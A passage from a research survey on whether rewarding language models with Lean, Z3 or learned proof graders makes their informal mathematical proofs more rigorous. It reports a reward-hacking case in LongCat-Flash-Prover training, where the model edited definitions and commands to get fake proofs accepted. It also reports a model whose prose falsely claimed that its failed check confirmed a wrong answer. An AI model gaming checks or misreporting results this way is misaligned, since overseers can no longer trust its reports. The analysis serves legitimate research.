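Verified examples led to more correct answers than random examples did, but not to more reasoning that passed the checks. On ProofWriter, the pass rate was slightly lower. It rose only after DPO on pairs of one passing and one failing response, by four to five points. Since the same system chose the pairs and measured the result, the reasoning could simply have become easier to translate.

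Another of their experiments shows that the pass rate can rise without accuracy improving. When Claude revised its failed ProofWriter responses using VeriCoT's feedback, without any training, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%.

### Checks while the model is still writing

A model can also run a check partway through its reasoning and change its approach if the check fails. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to alternate between prose and short Python programs. The programs use Z3 for logic and SymPy for algebra, and their output goes back into the text before the model continues.

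For the fine-tuning stage, DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 split them into parts and wrote a program to check each part, along with the output it expected. If the real output differed only slightly from the expected one, the language model rewrote the prose to match the real output. The researchers discarded examples with larger mismatches, which left 14,117. The second stage was online reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,525 harder problems, and each attempt could use up to four rounds of checking.

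The paper describes the reward in this second stage as penalizing logical fallacies, but the published formula has no term for the solver's verdict. A well-formed response earns about 1 point for its format, plus 3 for a right answer or minus 3 for a wrong one. The formula deducts a little for length and undefined tags, and more for too many program calls. A response could therefore earn nearly 4 points even if Z3 had refuted every step. The solver can help the model reach the right answer, but the reward is still an outcome reward as this report uses the term.

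The ablations compare models trained with and without the checks. The scores are the 7B model's percentages of right answers on competition mathematics (MATH-500), on questions about applying theorems (TheoremQA), and on average across six benchmarks.

| Training | MATH-500 | TheoremQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 29.1 | 30.0 |
| Fine-tuning, prose only | 56.6 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
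| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, prose only | 54.4 | 41.2 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuning with checks | 77.2 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with checks, no fine-tuning | 71.0 | 49.1 | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checks | 78.6 | 55.7 | 51.9 |

The 15-point lead in the average overstates what the checks add, because the prose-only model can't run code and the model it is compared with can use Python as a calculator. SimpleTIR, another 7B model that writes code mainly to calculate, scored 82.6% on MATH-500, higher than any model in the table. The prose-only model is also a weak control. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 75.0% on MATH-500 and averaged 43.7% with no further training.

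The paper measures the reasoning only by the share of reasoning steps that Z3 found "satisfiable", which rose from 14.7% to 17.0% between training steps 20 and 60. It treats these reasoning steps as formally proven, but "satisfiable" only means that some case fits all the conditions. PROOF-R1 searches for counterexamples, so a valid step comes out "unsatisfiable", as in one of the paper's examples, about price elasticity. The rise may therefore have little to do with whether the steps are valid.

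In one failure from an earlier version, which required a check after every part, the model's explanation contradicted its own check. The problem asks for the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). The model wrongly claimed that a cube divisible by 3 must be three times another cube, and arrived at 81. Its program printed that the reasoning was wrong, but the model then wrote that the check, "upon closer inspection", had confirmed 81. Cao and colleagues later made the checks optional, which improved the mathematics scores, but they didn't measure how often the final explanation matches the checks' output.

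Two smaller studies do put the solver's verdict into an online reward, both with GRPO and Qwen2.5-3B. *Logic-Verified GRPO* rewards each step that Z3 accepts in FOLIO and ProntoQA, another set of logic puzzles. Accuracy rose 8 to 10 points over the untrained model, and the other GRPO variant in the study improved by a similar amount. The main benefit was in calibration, the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy. *Rubric as Reward* combines Z3's verdict on each step with four other criteria, including how complete the reasoning is. A completeness criterion could discourage gaps that a solver would accept, although Z3 can't assess completeness.

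### A correct label beside a wrong explanation

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) tests a less direct way to tie prose to a checker, without reinforcement learning. Small language models learn to write an explanation followed by a short claim that a program can verify. During training, an extra loss term rewards internal representations of the explanation from which a simple classifier can more easily predict the program's verdict.

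In the Lean experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 a thousand examples, each with a theorem, a candidate proof, a short explanation and Lean's verdict. The classifier could then predict the verdict from the explanation 100% of the time, compared with 51% without the extra loss. It had learned to recognize the wording of the explanations, which came from a small pool of stock phrases for each kind of error. When the researchers paired a correct proof with a false explanation of why it fails, the classifier predicted failure.

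In a second setting, the model explains code and makes claims about it, such as how its running time grows with the size of the input. The representations matched the verified claims 98.6% of the time, but the prose often described something else. Given selection sort, a standard sorting method, the model correctly labelled the running time as proportional to n², but its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time proportional to n. About 18% of the explanations stated the right running time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

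This failure came partly from the training examples, which paired code with explanations of other programs. The more useful finding is that increasing the weight of the extra loss up to 10,000 times didn't improve the prose. The loss acts on the internal representation, and it stops correcting the model once the classifier is always right. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the reward has to depend on the words the model writes, and they suggest reinforcement learning with a verifier. Such a reward would have to cover the prose itself, unlike PROOF-R1's step scores.

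### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no known study uses Lean to reward informal mathematical proofs and then has experts or an independent grader mark the prose. *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* comes closest in its use of Lean, and Xu and colleagues come closest in how they assess the reasoning.

The time and expense of checking may explain part of this gap, since both the Lean and the Isabelle studies describe it as slow or expensive. Both studies also used GPT-4o, and current models are much better at writing formal mathematics. The marking could be inexpensive, at least for a pilot, because researchers could start with proofs from models they have already trained.

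The table summarizes the studies that report results.

| Study | Checker | Domain | Training | Measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* | Lean | Word problems and competition mathematics | Fine-tuning on verified solutions, then DPO | Answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Isabelle | Logic puzzles and everyday inference | Fine-tuning on top-scoring responses, then DPO | Answers; prose, by hand, on 100 right answers |
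| Feng and colleagues | Z3 | Logic puzzles and biomedical questions | Fine-tuning on verified reasoning, then DPO | Answers; formal validity, by the same checker |
| Cao and colleagues | Z3 and SymPy | Logic, mathematics and science | Fine-tuning, then online GRPO with an outcome reward | Answers; share of satisfiable steps |
| *Logic-Verified GRPO* | Z3 | Logic puzzles | Online GRPO with step rewards | Answers; calibration |
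| Ananthula and Kumarappan | Lean and other programs | Simple theorems, code, Go and fact-checking | Supervised training with an extra loss | Verdicts predicted from internal states; prose, in the code setting |

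## What reports on training Lean provers show about informal reasoning

Companies that train large Lean provers reward models for formal proofs on a far larger scale than the studies above. They could have run much of the missing experiment by also asking those models for prose proofs and having people grade them. Of the provers below, only LongCat-Flash-Prover has published informal scores that readers can compare with those of a similar general model. Its scores are mostly a little lower, and they measure answers and working programs rather than proofs.

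### LongCat-Flash-Prover

The Chinese technology company Meituan released *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The model has 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of which are active at a time. It divides its formal work into three tasks.

- In autoformalization, the model turns a problem in ordinary language into a Lean statement. Lean checks the syntax, and a language model checks that the meaning hasn't changed.
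- In sketching, it proves the theorem from a few helper lemmas and puts `sorry` in place of the lemmas' own proofs.
- In proving, it either writes a whole proof at once or fills in the missing proofs in a sketch.

The model can call checking tools during each task, read their error messages and try again. It was tested on PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems stated in Lean, with a budget of 32 attempts. It solved 4.9% of the problems by writing whole proofs without tools. Using tools raised this to 10.4%, and adding sketches raised it to 28.9%.

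All three tasks end in Lean code, so none directly rewards a good informal proof. To keep the model's other abilities, the team mixed in general data on conversation, science, coding, tool use, search, knowledge and safety, some of it from the training data of LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, Meituan's general reasoning model. The team then compared the two models on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it scores | General model | Lean prover | Change |
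|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition answers | 99.6 | 97.7 | −1.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | Competition answers | 93.4 | 90.8 | −2.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Competition answers | 78.6 | 77.3 | −1.3 |
| AMO-Bench, English | Competition answers | 61.6 | 62.2 | +0.6 |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese | Competition answers | 56.8 | 57.3 | +0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple-choice science | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Working programs | 82.8 | 81.8 | −1.0 |
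| OJBench | Working programs | 42.2 | 41.8 | −0.4 |

The prover does slightly worse on six benchmarks and slightly better on two, averaging 73.5% compared with 74.4%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and each model answered every problem 16 times, so a fall of 1.9 points means about 11 wrong responses out of 480 instead of 2.

The team describes this result in three ways. In the introduction, it first calls the prover "a significant leap" over the general model in both informal and formal reasoning, then describes the two models' informal performance as comparable. When discussing the table, it concludes that formal training causes some loss of informal ability, which it considers acceptable. "Comparable" is a fair description of these numbers, but "a significant leap" isn't.

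We can't be sure that Lean training caused even the small loss. The general model is a useful comparison because, according to the team, it had no reinforcement learning aimed at formal reasoning. But the prover started from an earlier version of that model and received only a sample of its general data. A third model, trained on the same sample without the Lean tasks, would separate the effect of Lean training from the effect of less general training. If it scored below the prover, Lean training would have helped, even though the prover scores below the finished general model.

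The table does not show how rigorous the prover's prose is. In the PRoSFI experiment, two models with almost the same accuracy on ProverQA-Hard differed by 54 points in soundness. LongCat-Flash-Prover's prose could likewise have become much more or less rigorous without much change in the model's answers.

### When the Lean reward itself went wrong

The LongCat team also found that a rising Lean pass rate can be a misleading measure of formal proving. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed jumped. The team's checks confirmed that the code compiled and that the target theorem hadn't changed, but the model could edit everything around the theorem, including definitions and special commands, and had learned to use those edits to get fake proofs accepted.

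The researchers wrote a stricter check that examines the structure of the code, then restarted training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems.

| Check | Uncorrected run, step 100 | Corrected run, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Theorem also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Structure of the code also passes | 286 | 499 |

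The uncorrected model passed the original checks more often, but the corrected model produced about 74% more valid proofs. Because the training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, rewarding a fake proof can also reinforce whatever prose reasoning the model wrote before it.

### Seed-Prover and the use of prose to guide Lean

ByteDance's provers rely much more on informal proofs. When training the first version, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), the researchers sometimes put a natural-language hint or a complete informal proof in the prompt, so the model learned to use natural-language reasoning it was given. The reward was still 1 if the model proved the formal statement in Lean and 0 if it didn't, with a penalty for not stating lemmas before the main theorem.

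*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of three models. A natural-language prover first writes an informal proof divided into lemmas. A sketch model turns this into a Lean outline in which the lemmas are still unproved. A Lean prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it can't do either, the system generates an informal proof of that lemma and breaks the lemma down in the same way. If it disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the outline.

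The Lean prover gets a reward of +1 for a proof that Lean verifies and −1 otherwise. The sketch model's reward combines formal and informal checks:

R = 1 if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7

R = −1 otherwise

Here N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is the score from Lean's check of the outline, and S_NL is a language model's score for the outline's mathematical quality. S_NL covers how well the outline follows the informal proof and whether the lemmas are easier than the original theorem. Before this scoring, the natural-language prover checks every lemma, and S_NL is −1 if any is false.

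If an outline for the theorem about n³ − n includes the false lemma from Proof C, that one of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 6, the natural-language prover should find a counterexample, such as 2, 3 and 4, and reject the outline. The researchers use it because this takes less compute than having a Lean prover disprove the lemma. Here, a model that reasons in prose is helping to train one that writes Lean, whereas transfer would require training in Lean to affect reasoning in prose.

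The report doesn't describe the reward used to train the natural-language prover. It says only that ByteDance started with its general model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, and optimized it for natural-language proving. The system's success therefore can't show that Lean rewards improved the informal proofs. The Lean prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, and the whole system solved 580. The informal proofs probably contributed to the increase, but the whole system also searched for much longer.

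During reinforcement learning, the Lean prover's success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average length of an attempt fell from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. An attempt includes natural-language reasoning, code and tool calls. The reasoning in the shorter attempts might be less repetitive, or it might leave out more justification. The researchers report the lengths and the number of tool calls, but no assessment of the prose.

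This system could produce a training signal for informal proofs. When the Lean prover disproves a lemma, either the informal proof contained a false claim or the sketch model mistranslated the proof. If a check ruled out mistranslation, training could penalize the natural-language prover. That might reduce false claims but not unjustified steps, because the Lean prover would fill those in. The ByteDance team describes using disproved lemmas only to revise outlines while solving a problem.

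ByteDance's view of informal proofs changed between the two reports. In July 2025, its researchers argued that reinforcement learning on natural-language proofs was very difficult because the proofs were hard to check. By December, they wrote that specialized training had made such proofs highly rigorous, and they asked whether formal proving was still worth pursuing. They cited, among other examples, DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained without Lean and came close to a perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition. They contrasted it with AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean-based system, which solved 56.1% of PutnamBench using about 500 days of processor time per problem. They still thought Lean was worthwhile, partly because it provides reliable feedback for training.

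### Does a prover's Lean depend on its own prose?

Many provers write some natural-language reasoning before or between pieces of Lean code. If that reasoning affects whether the proof passes, a Lean reward can favor better reasoning. Lean-STaR, an early system, put informal "thoughts" between tactics. Tan writes that its developers trained it only on thoughts and tactics from proofs that Lean had verified. But a bad thought could stay in the training data if the tactic after it worked anyway.

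In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the plan and the proof more closely. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a general model, to analyze a theorem in natural language and then write a Lean outline. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the missing proofs. The researchers joined each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and used several hundred of these examples to start training the new prover. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 for the rest.

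During this training, the proofs often departed from the lemmas in the model's own plan. This is a problem for the idea that Lean rewards improve planning, because a proof that departs from a wrong plan can still pass, and the reward then reinforces the plan along with the proof. To address this, the researchers added a consistency reward early in training, which penalized proofs for leaving out any planned lemma. They report that this made the proofs more accurate, especially for theorems that need several steps.

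The consistency reward should work well against the fault in Proof C. If the plan includes that proof's false lemma, the Lean proof must include it too, and Lean can't verify it. The reward may not catch the fault in Proof B, whose plan might have only one lemma, that the product of the three integers is divisible by 6. The six-case check described earlier proves this lemma, so the Lean proof would pass and match its plan even though the plan gives no reason for the main claim.

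DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved more problems in Lean when it wrote out its reasoning before the code. On MiniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem, the largest version solved 82.4% this way and 73.8% when it went straight to the code. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 75.6% and 68.0%, respectively. The content of the reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the large model wrote about nine times as much text when it reasoned first, and the researchers gave that mode an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

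Kimina-Prover's developers, working at about the same time, used the reverse order. According to Ren and colleagues, the developers started with finished formal proofs and their informal counterparts, then had general models write reasoning that could have led to them. The reasoning in these first examples therefore couldn't have guided the proofs. *Prover Agent* (2025) describes the later reward as a pass or fail for correctness plus a consistency penalty. Later training could have made the reasoning more useful, but the reward doesn't show whether it did.

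*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of whether a prover uses its earlier reasoning. The model revises failed proofs with the help of Lean's error messages. Its performance fell significantly when the researchers removed those messages, but only slightly when they kept the messages and removed the reasoning from earlier attempts. The earlier reasoning therefore helped somewhat. Replacing it with a plausible but wrong argument would show whether its accuracy mattered.

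At the other extreme, Kim and Yun trained models that write Lean without any natural-language reasoning. They give two examples in which training seems to have made the model more careful. To prove an upper bound in a problem from the 1960 IMO, the original model called `nlinarith` immediately and failed. The model trained with rewards for individual tactics proved some intermediate facts first, and then `nlinarith` succeeded. In a problem from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises, the trained model first rewrote the problem in a more convenient form, while the original model went straight to the inequalities and failed. These habits would also be useful in an informal proof, but the researchers selected both examples, and the models wrote no prose that could show whether the habits carry over.

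### FormalMATH's test of supplied solutions

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared a prover's own reasoning with a solution supplied to it. The experiment used two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an older 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained only by imitation, and the other also had reinforcement learning with Lean's verdicts. The table gives the percentage of 425 problems that each version solved within 3,200 attempts.

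| Version | Straight to Lean | With a supplied solution | With its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.0 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Imitation and Lean rewards | 49.8 | 51.2 | 51.7 |

Informal solutions written by people helped both versions, though slightly less than the models' own reasoning did. After Lean-based training, the difference was only half a percentage point, or about two problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that the human-written solutions add noise instead of clarity, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

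The model's own reasoning also helped less after Lean-based training. It added 3.6 points before the training and 1.9 after, or about 15 problems compared with 8. If Lean rewards were making this model's plans more useful, we might expect the benefit to grow. But the sample is too small to rule out that the plans improved, and with so many attempts per problem, even a model with poor plans has many chances to succeed.

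Yu and colleagues also examined 100 failed proofs from each version. The first version misused automatic tactics in 62% of its failed proofs and the second in 65%, so there is no sign that Lean rewards made the model rely on these tactics less. But these percentages cover only failures, and the two versions failed on different problems.

One of their examples, the theorem that x³ + y⁴ = 7 has no integer solutions, shows how useful a formal check can be. The attempt that used an informal solution failed in Lean. The informal argument was wrong and extra detail could not have repaired it, although the researchers say it was correct in outline but lacked details that Lean needed. It relies on two false claims about remainders on division by 7. The first is that y⁴ can leave only 0, 1 or 2, but 3⁴ = 81 leaves 4. The second is that x³ + y⁴ can never be a multiple of 7, but x = −1 and y = 1 give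 a total of 0.

When the model reasoned on its own, it used remainders on division by 13. Cubes can then leave 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, and fourth powers can leave 0, 1, 3 or 9. No cube remainder and fourth-power remainder add up to 7 or 20, so the proof works. A Lean reward could help most in cases like this, because the informal argument contains a false claim that human readers missed.

Later work has weakened the result about supplied solutions. By the end of 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 was using informal proofs to plan nearly all of its Lean work. Its sketch model turns an informal argument into lemmas small enough for a Lean prover, a step DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had to do on its own.

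### What the reports measured

The table separates the provers by what their developers found out about informal ability.

| Source | What the Lean-based reward covers | Informal tests of the trained prover | Informal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongCat-Flash-Prover* | Lean statements, outlines and proofs | Answers and programs | Roughly preserved |
| *Seed-Prover 1.5* | Outlines and proofs | None | Not measured |
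| Ren and colleagues | Proofs and, early on, their match with the plan | None | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues | Proofs and corrections | None | Not measured |
| Kim and Yun | Whole proofs and individual tactics | None | Not measured |

None of these reports finds that informal ability improved. Ren and colleagues compare formal and informal results on 15 AIME problems. DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to 8 of them in natural language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 6 in Lean. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap between informal and formal reasoning is narrowing. But the prover already had the correct answers in its Lean statements, and it is a different model from the one that worked in natural language. They did not test the prover on the same problems in natural language, though this would have been easy to do.

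Outside experts have read some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's prose for the FATE benchmark, including the faulty proof described earlier about a group with 396 elements. That proof shows that a model can still skip the central step of an argument after extensive training with Lean. Without similar proofs from before that training, we can't tell whether such faults have become more or less common.

AlphaProof's best-known results, its PutnamBench score and its Lean solutions to three problems from the 2024 IMO, are also formal. They are strong evidence that reinforcement learning with Lean produces good formal provers, but formal and informal benchmarks test different things.

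### General models and the Riemann hypothesis

Most people who ask an AI for a proof use a general model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Good Lean code from one of these models doesn't show whether its developer used Lean's verdicts as a reward. For example, the LongCat team found that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly translated 93.5% of PutnamBench's problems into Lean within eight attempts, while the best open specialist model managed 85.9%. The team attributed this to transfer from general training because, it said, Anthropic hadn't specifically optimized Claude for the task, which may be true but can't be confirmed from a benchmark score.

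The same team found that general models were much worse than LongCat-Flash-Prover at proving theorems in Lean. Gemini 3 Pro solved 56.2% of MiniF2F and 1.2% of PutnamBench, while LongCat-Flash-Prover solved 93.9% and 28.9% using sketches. Newer general models are far better at proving theorems in Lean. Their progress could come from training with Lean rewards, more formal proofs in their training data, or better reasoning overall. To show that Lean training improves prose proofs, a laboratory would need to disclose how much of a model's reinforcement learning used Lean and compare the model's prose proofs with those of a version trained without Lean.

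The most impressive formal proof so far doesn't avoid this problem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

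The certificate shows that the theorem is true, but not how rigorous Claude's prose is, because Lean checked only the code. Reading the original proof at one line per second would take about 197 days without a break, and even the shorter version would take 21 hours. So most mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true will need an informal account.

If Claude writes that account, it could still contain unjustified steps, vague passages and false claims. Readers might be less likely to notice them because they already know the conclusion is correct. Number theorists could mark the account for faults, as experts do with olympiad proofs. This would measure how rigorous Claude's prose is, but not whether Lean rewards made it more rigorous.

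## Graders that read prose directly, and graders trained on formal checks

Developers can train a model to write better prose proofs by having a learned grader read each proof and using its score as the reward. This avoids translating the proof into Lean, and the grader can penalize a gap covered by "clearly" that Lean's automation would fill. But a learned grader can misjudge a proof in ways that Lean's kernel can't.

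### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading the grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that later systems have copied. A verifier scores proofs, a meta-verifier checks the verifier's criticisms, and a generator learns to write proofs that score well.

The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with fatal errors or severe omissions gets 0. Of the three proofs about n³ − n, Proof A should get 1 and the other two 0. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had experts score a sample of the proofs. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier receives a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|.

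A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaw. To prevent this, the researchers had experts score the verifier's criticisms too, trained the meta-verifier on those scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the score the meta-verifier gave. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This may slightly overstate the improvement, because the verifier was also rewarded for scoring well with the meta-verifier.

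The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24q(1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and q is the meta-verification mark for the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets 0. With q = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | Generator admits the faults | Generator claims a perfect proof |
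|---|---|---|
| Complete and rigorous | – | 1.00 |
| Minor errors or omissions | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Fatal errors or severe omissions | 0.24 | 0 |

The credit for honesty matters most on hard problems. If all eight attempts at a problem are fatally flawed and the model acknowledges this in two of them, the standard GRPO formula gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if the two had been correct and the rest wrong. An ordinary Lean reward gives no such credit, because a proof with a gap fails whether or not the model acknowledges the gap.

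As the generator improved, the verifier needed harder training examples. The researchers had it read each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check its objections. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest readings, the proof got the score they gave, and if no reading produced a valid objection, it got 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts. Repeated reading works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a fault in 10% of readings, 64 independent readings will find it 99.9% of the time. But a proof whose only faults are ones the verifier never detects gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept those faults.

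Experts marked the final model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. It reached these scores by searching through large pools of proofs and checking each one 64 times. The marks show that a model trained on graded prose can write rigorous proofs, but not how much the reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues compare the model with other companies' systems and not with a copy trained on final answers or on Lean.

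### QED-Nano: how much came from the reward

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a learned grader to train a model with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO on problems from a set of about 5,000. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme listing the steps that earn points, the claims that earn nothing and the errors that lose points. A model smaller than Gemini 3 Pro marked each proof against the scheme, and that mark was the reward.

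To choose that smaller model, the researchers compared graders' marks with reference marks after subtracting each problem's average mark. This suits GRPO, where giving every attempt at a problem one point too many does no harm. On 438 solutions that people had marked, GPT-OSS-20B was off by an average of 1.21 points with a prompt that demanded strict adherence to the marking scheme, and by 1.36 to 1.57 with four other prompts. On problems like those in training, with Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the reference, the six-times-larger GPT-OSS-120B was hardly better (1.16 points against 1.19), so they chose the smaller one. An error of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale is still large. The measure also treats all errors alike, so it wouldn't show whether a grader was lenient only about missing reasons.

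The table gives average scores as percentages. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in the first two columns, and the last column shows scores for final answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
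| QED-Nano with a long search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation. Reinforcement learning with the grader added only half a point there, which could easily be noise, but 11.6 points on ProofBench. The training schemes follow the method that Ma and colleagues developed for ProofBench, so the model may have partly adapted to that style of marking.

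An evaluator on the team also read some of the proofs. The starting model's proofs often contained circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, while QED-Nano's were usually well structured, explicit and easy to follow. This is direct, though informal, evidence of fewer faults in prose, but it doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning.

Training on proofs also raised the score for final answers by 10 points, although none of the training problems asked only for an answer. But when Qu and colleagues ran QED-Nano inside a search procedure designed for rigorous proofs, its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. They explain that correct answers often come from solutions that skip details, which the procedure rejects.

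### Nemotron at the 2026 olympiad

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 IMO. The system used no formal prover in the contest or in the specialist training before it. The team trained two specialists from NVIDIA's general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. They trained one to imitate proofs and critiques by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the other with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. The reinforcement learning used DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, but raised the weight on the proof's score from 0.76 to 1 and cut the weight on honest self-assessment from 0.24 to 0.

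The team tested each version on 30 problems, letting it write, check and revise its own proofs. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the results. The general model scored 162 out of 210, and the version with reinforcement learning scored 180. This resembles the missing Lean experiment, except that a learned grader supplied the reward instead of Lean. But the team ran no control with a different reward, and some of the 18-point gain may come from better checking instead of better writing.

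The reinforcement learning made the model a stricter checker, even though it rewarded only proof writing. In a test on 300 proofs, the general model accepted 31.6% of the incorrect ones, and the trained version accepted 12.4%. The trained version also rejected 64.2% of the correct proofs, compared with 22.8% for the general model.

In the contest, the system began with 384 attempts at each problem. Each of the two specialists judged every attempt eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the system revised the best ones and tried again, for up to eight rounds. The rule is strict because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one usually just delays it. The table shows how looser rules would have done on the same 300 proofs, with the jury's marks taken as correct.

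| Full marks required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The team used these rules to stop a search, but they could also serve as rewards. In the earlier notation, the strictest rule has a = 0.187 and b = 0.011. If 30% of proofs are rigorous, the GRPO advantages would be about +0.50 for rigorous proofs and −0.22 for the others. The loosest rule would give +0.63 and −0.27. When Gemini translated proofs into Lean for Gui and colleagues, the advantages were only +0.09 and −0.04 where the flaw was a deleted justification. The comparison is biased in favor of the prose graders, because many of the flawed olympiad proofs presumably had worse faults than one missing justification, and because other language models decided which proofs were correct.

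Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, just above the gold-medal threshold of 29. It solved four problems completely and got one point on each of the other two, Problems 3 and 6. The system's own verifier and the outside jury had both estimated about 32. Moshkov and colleagues trace the whole difference to those two problems and call it "a shared blind spot in model-based verification".

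The models' shared error was fairly small in this case. The four complete solutions account for 28 points, so the models gave the other two proofs about 4 points in total, while the official graders gave them 2. Neither proof had passed the 16-judgment rule, but the system submitted them because it had nothing better. Anyone planning an experiment should be concerned that two sets of models from different companies agreed on the wrong total, because their agreement was no evidence that it was right.

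The system made a worse error on the 30 test problems. It accepted 25 proofs, of which the jury gave 23 full marks, one 6 out of 7, and one 0. The proof that scored 0 relied on the false assumption that rearranging the columns of a configuration would not change the problem, and a counterexample refutes its supposed optimum. The general model and both specialists had given this proof full marks in all 24 of their judgments.

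### Would Lean have caught these errors?

Lean would almost certainly have rejected the proof about columns, because its conclusion is false. If the Lean statement matches the problem and includes the claimed optimum, it has no valid proof, no matter how much the translator repairs the argument.

Problems 3 and 6 are different because the official graders withheld credit for an argument. Lean passes or fails a proof and cannot award one point out of seven. If it had passed the four complete solutions and failed the other two, a score estimated from Lean would have been 28, two points too low instead of two points too high.

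Even the failures aren't certain, because a strong prover might supply a missing argument. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 on the same contest, so a model can solve both problems completely. A translator that capable could turn a broken proof into a valid one of its own. An incomplete proof may also contain nothing false for Lean to find. Of the 137 student proofs that Guo and colleagues collected for LeanSide, 24 had only correct steps but didn't reach the result.

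Translating a proof into Lean would be a large job. *JURY-RL* (2026) formalizes only question-answer pairs, and it already needs an autoformalizer, Lean, and a component that compares the formal version with the original in both directions. An olympiad proof would need the same treatment for every definition, lemma and step. The prover would also have to be restricted so that it could do routine algebra but not supply the main idea. Setting that restriction would require judging what a reader would accept without explanation, which is the judgment a prose grader makes.

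### Two Lean provers marked on their prose

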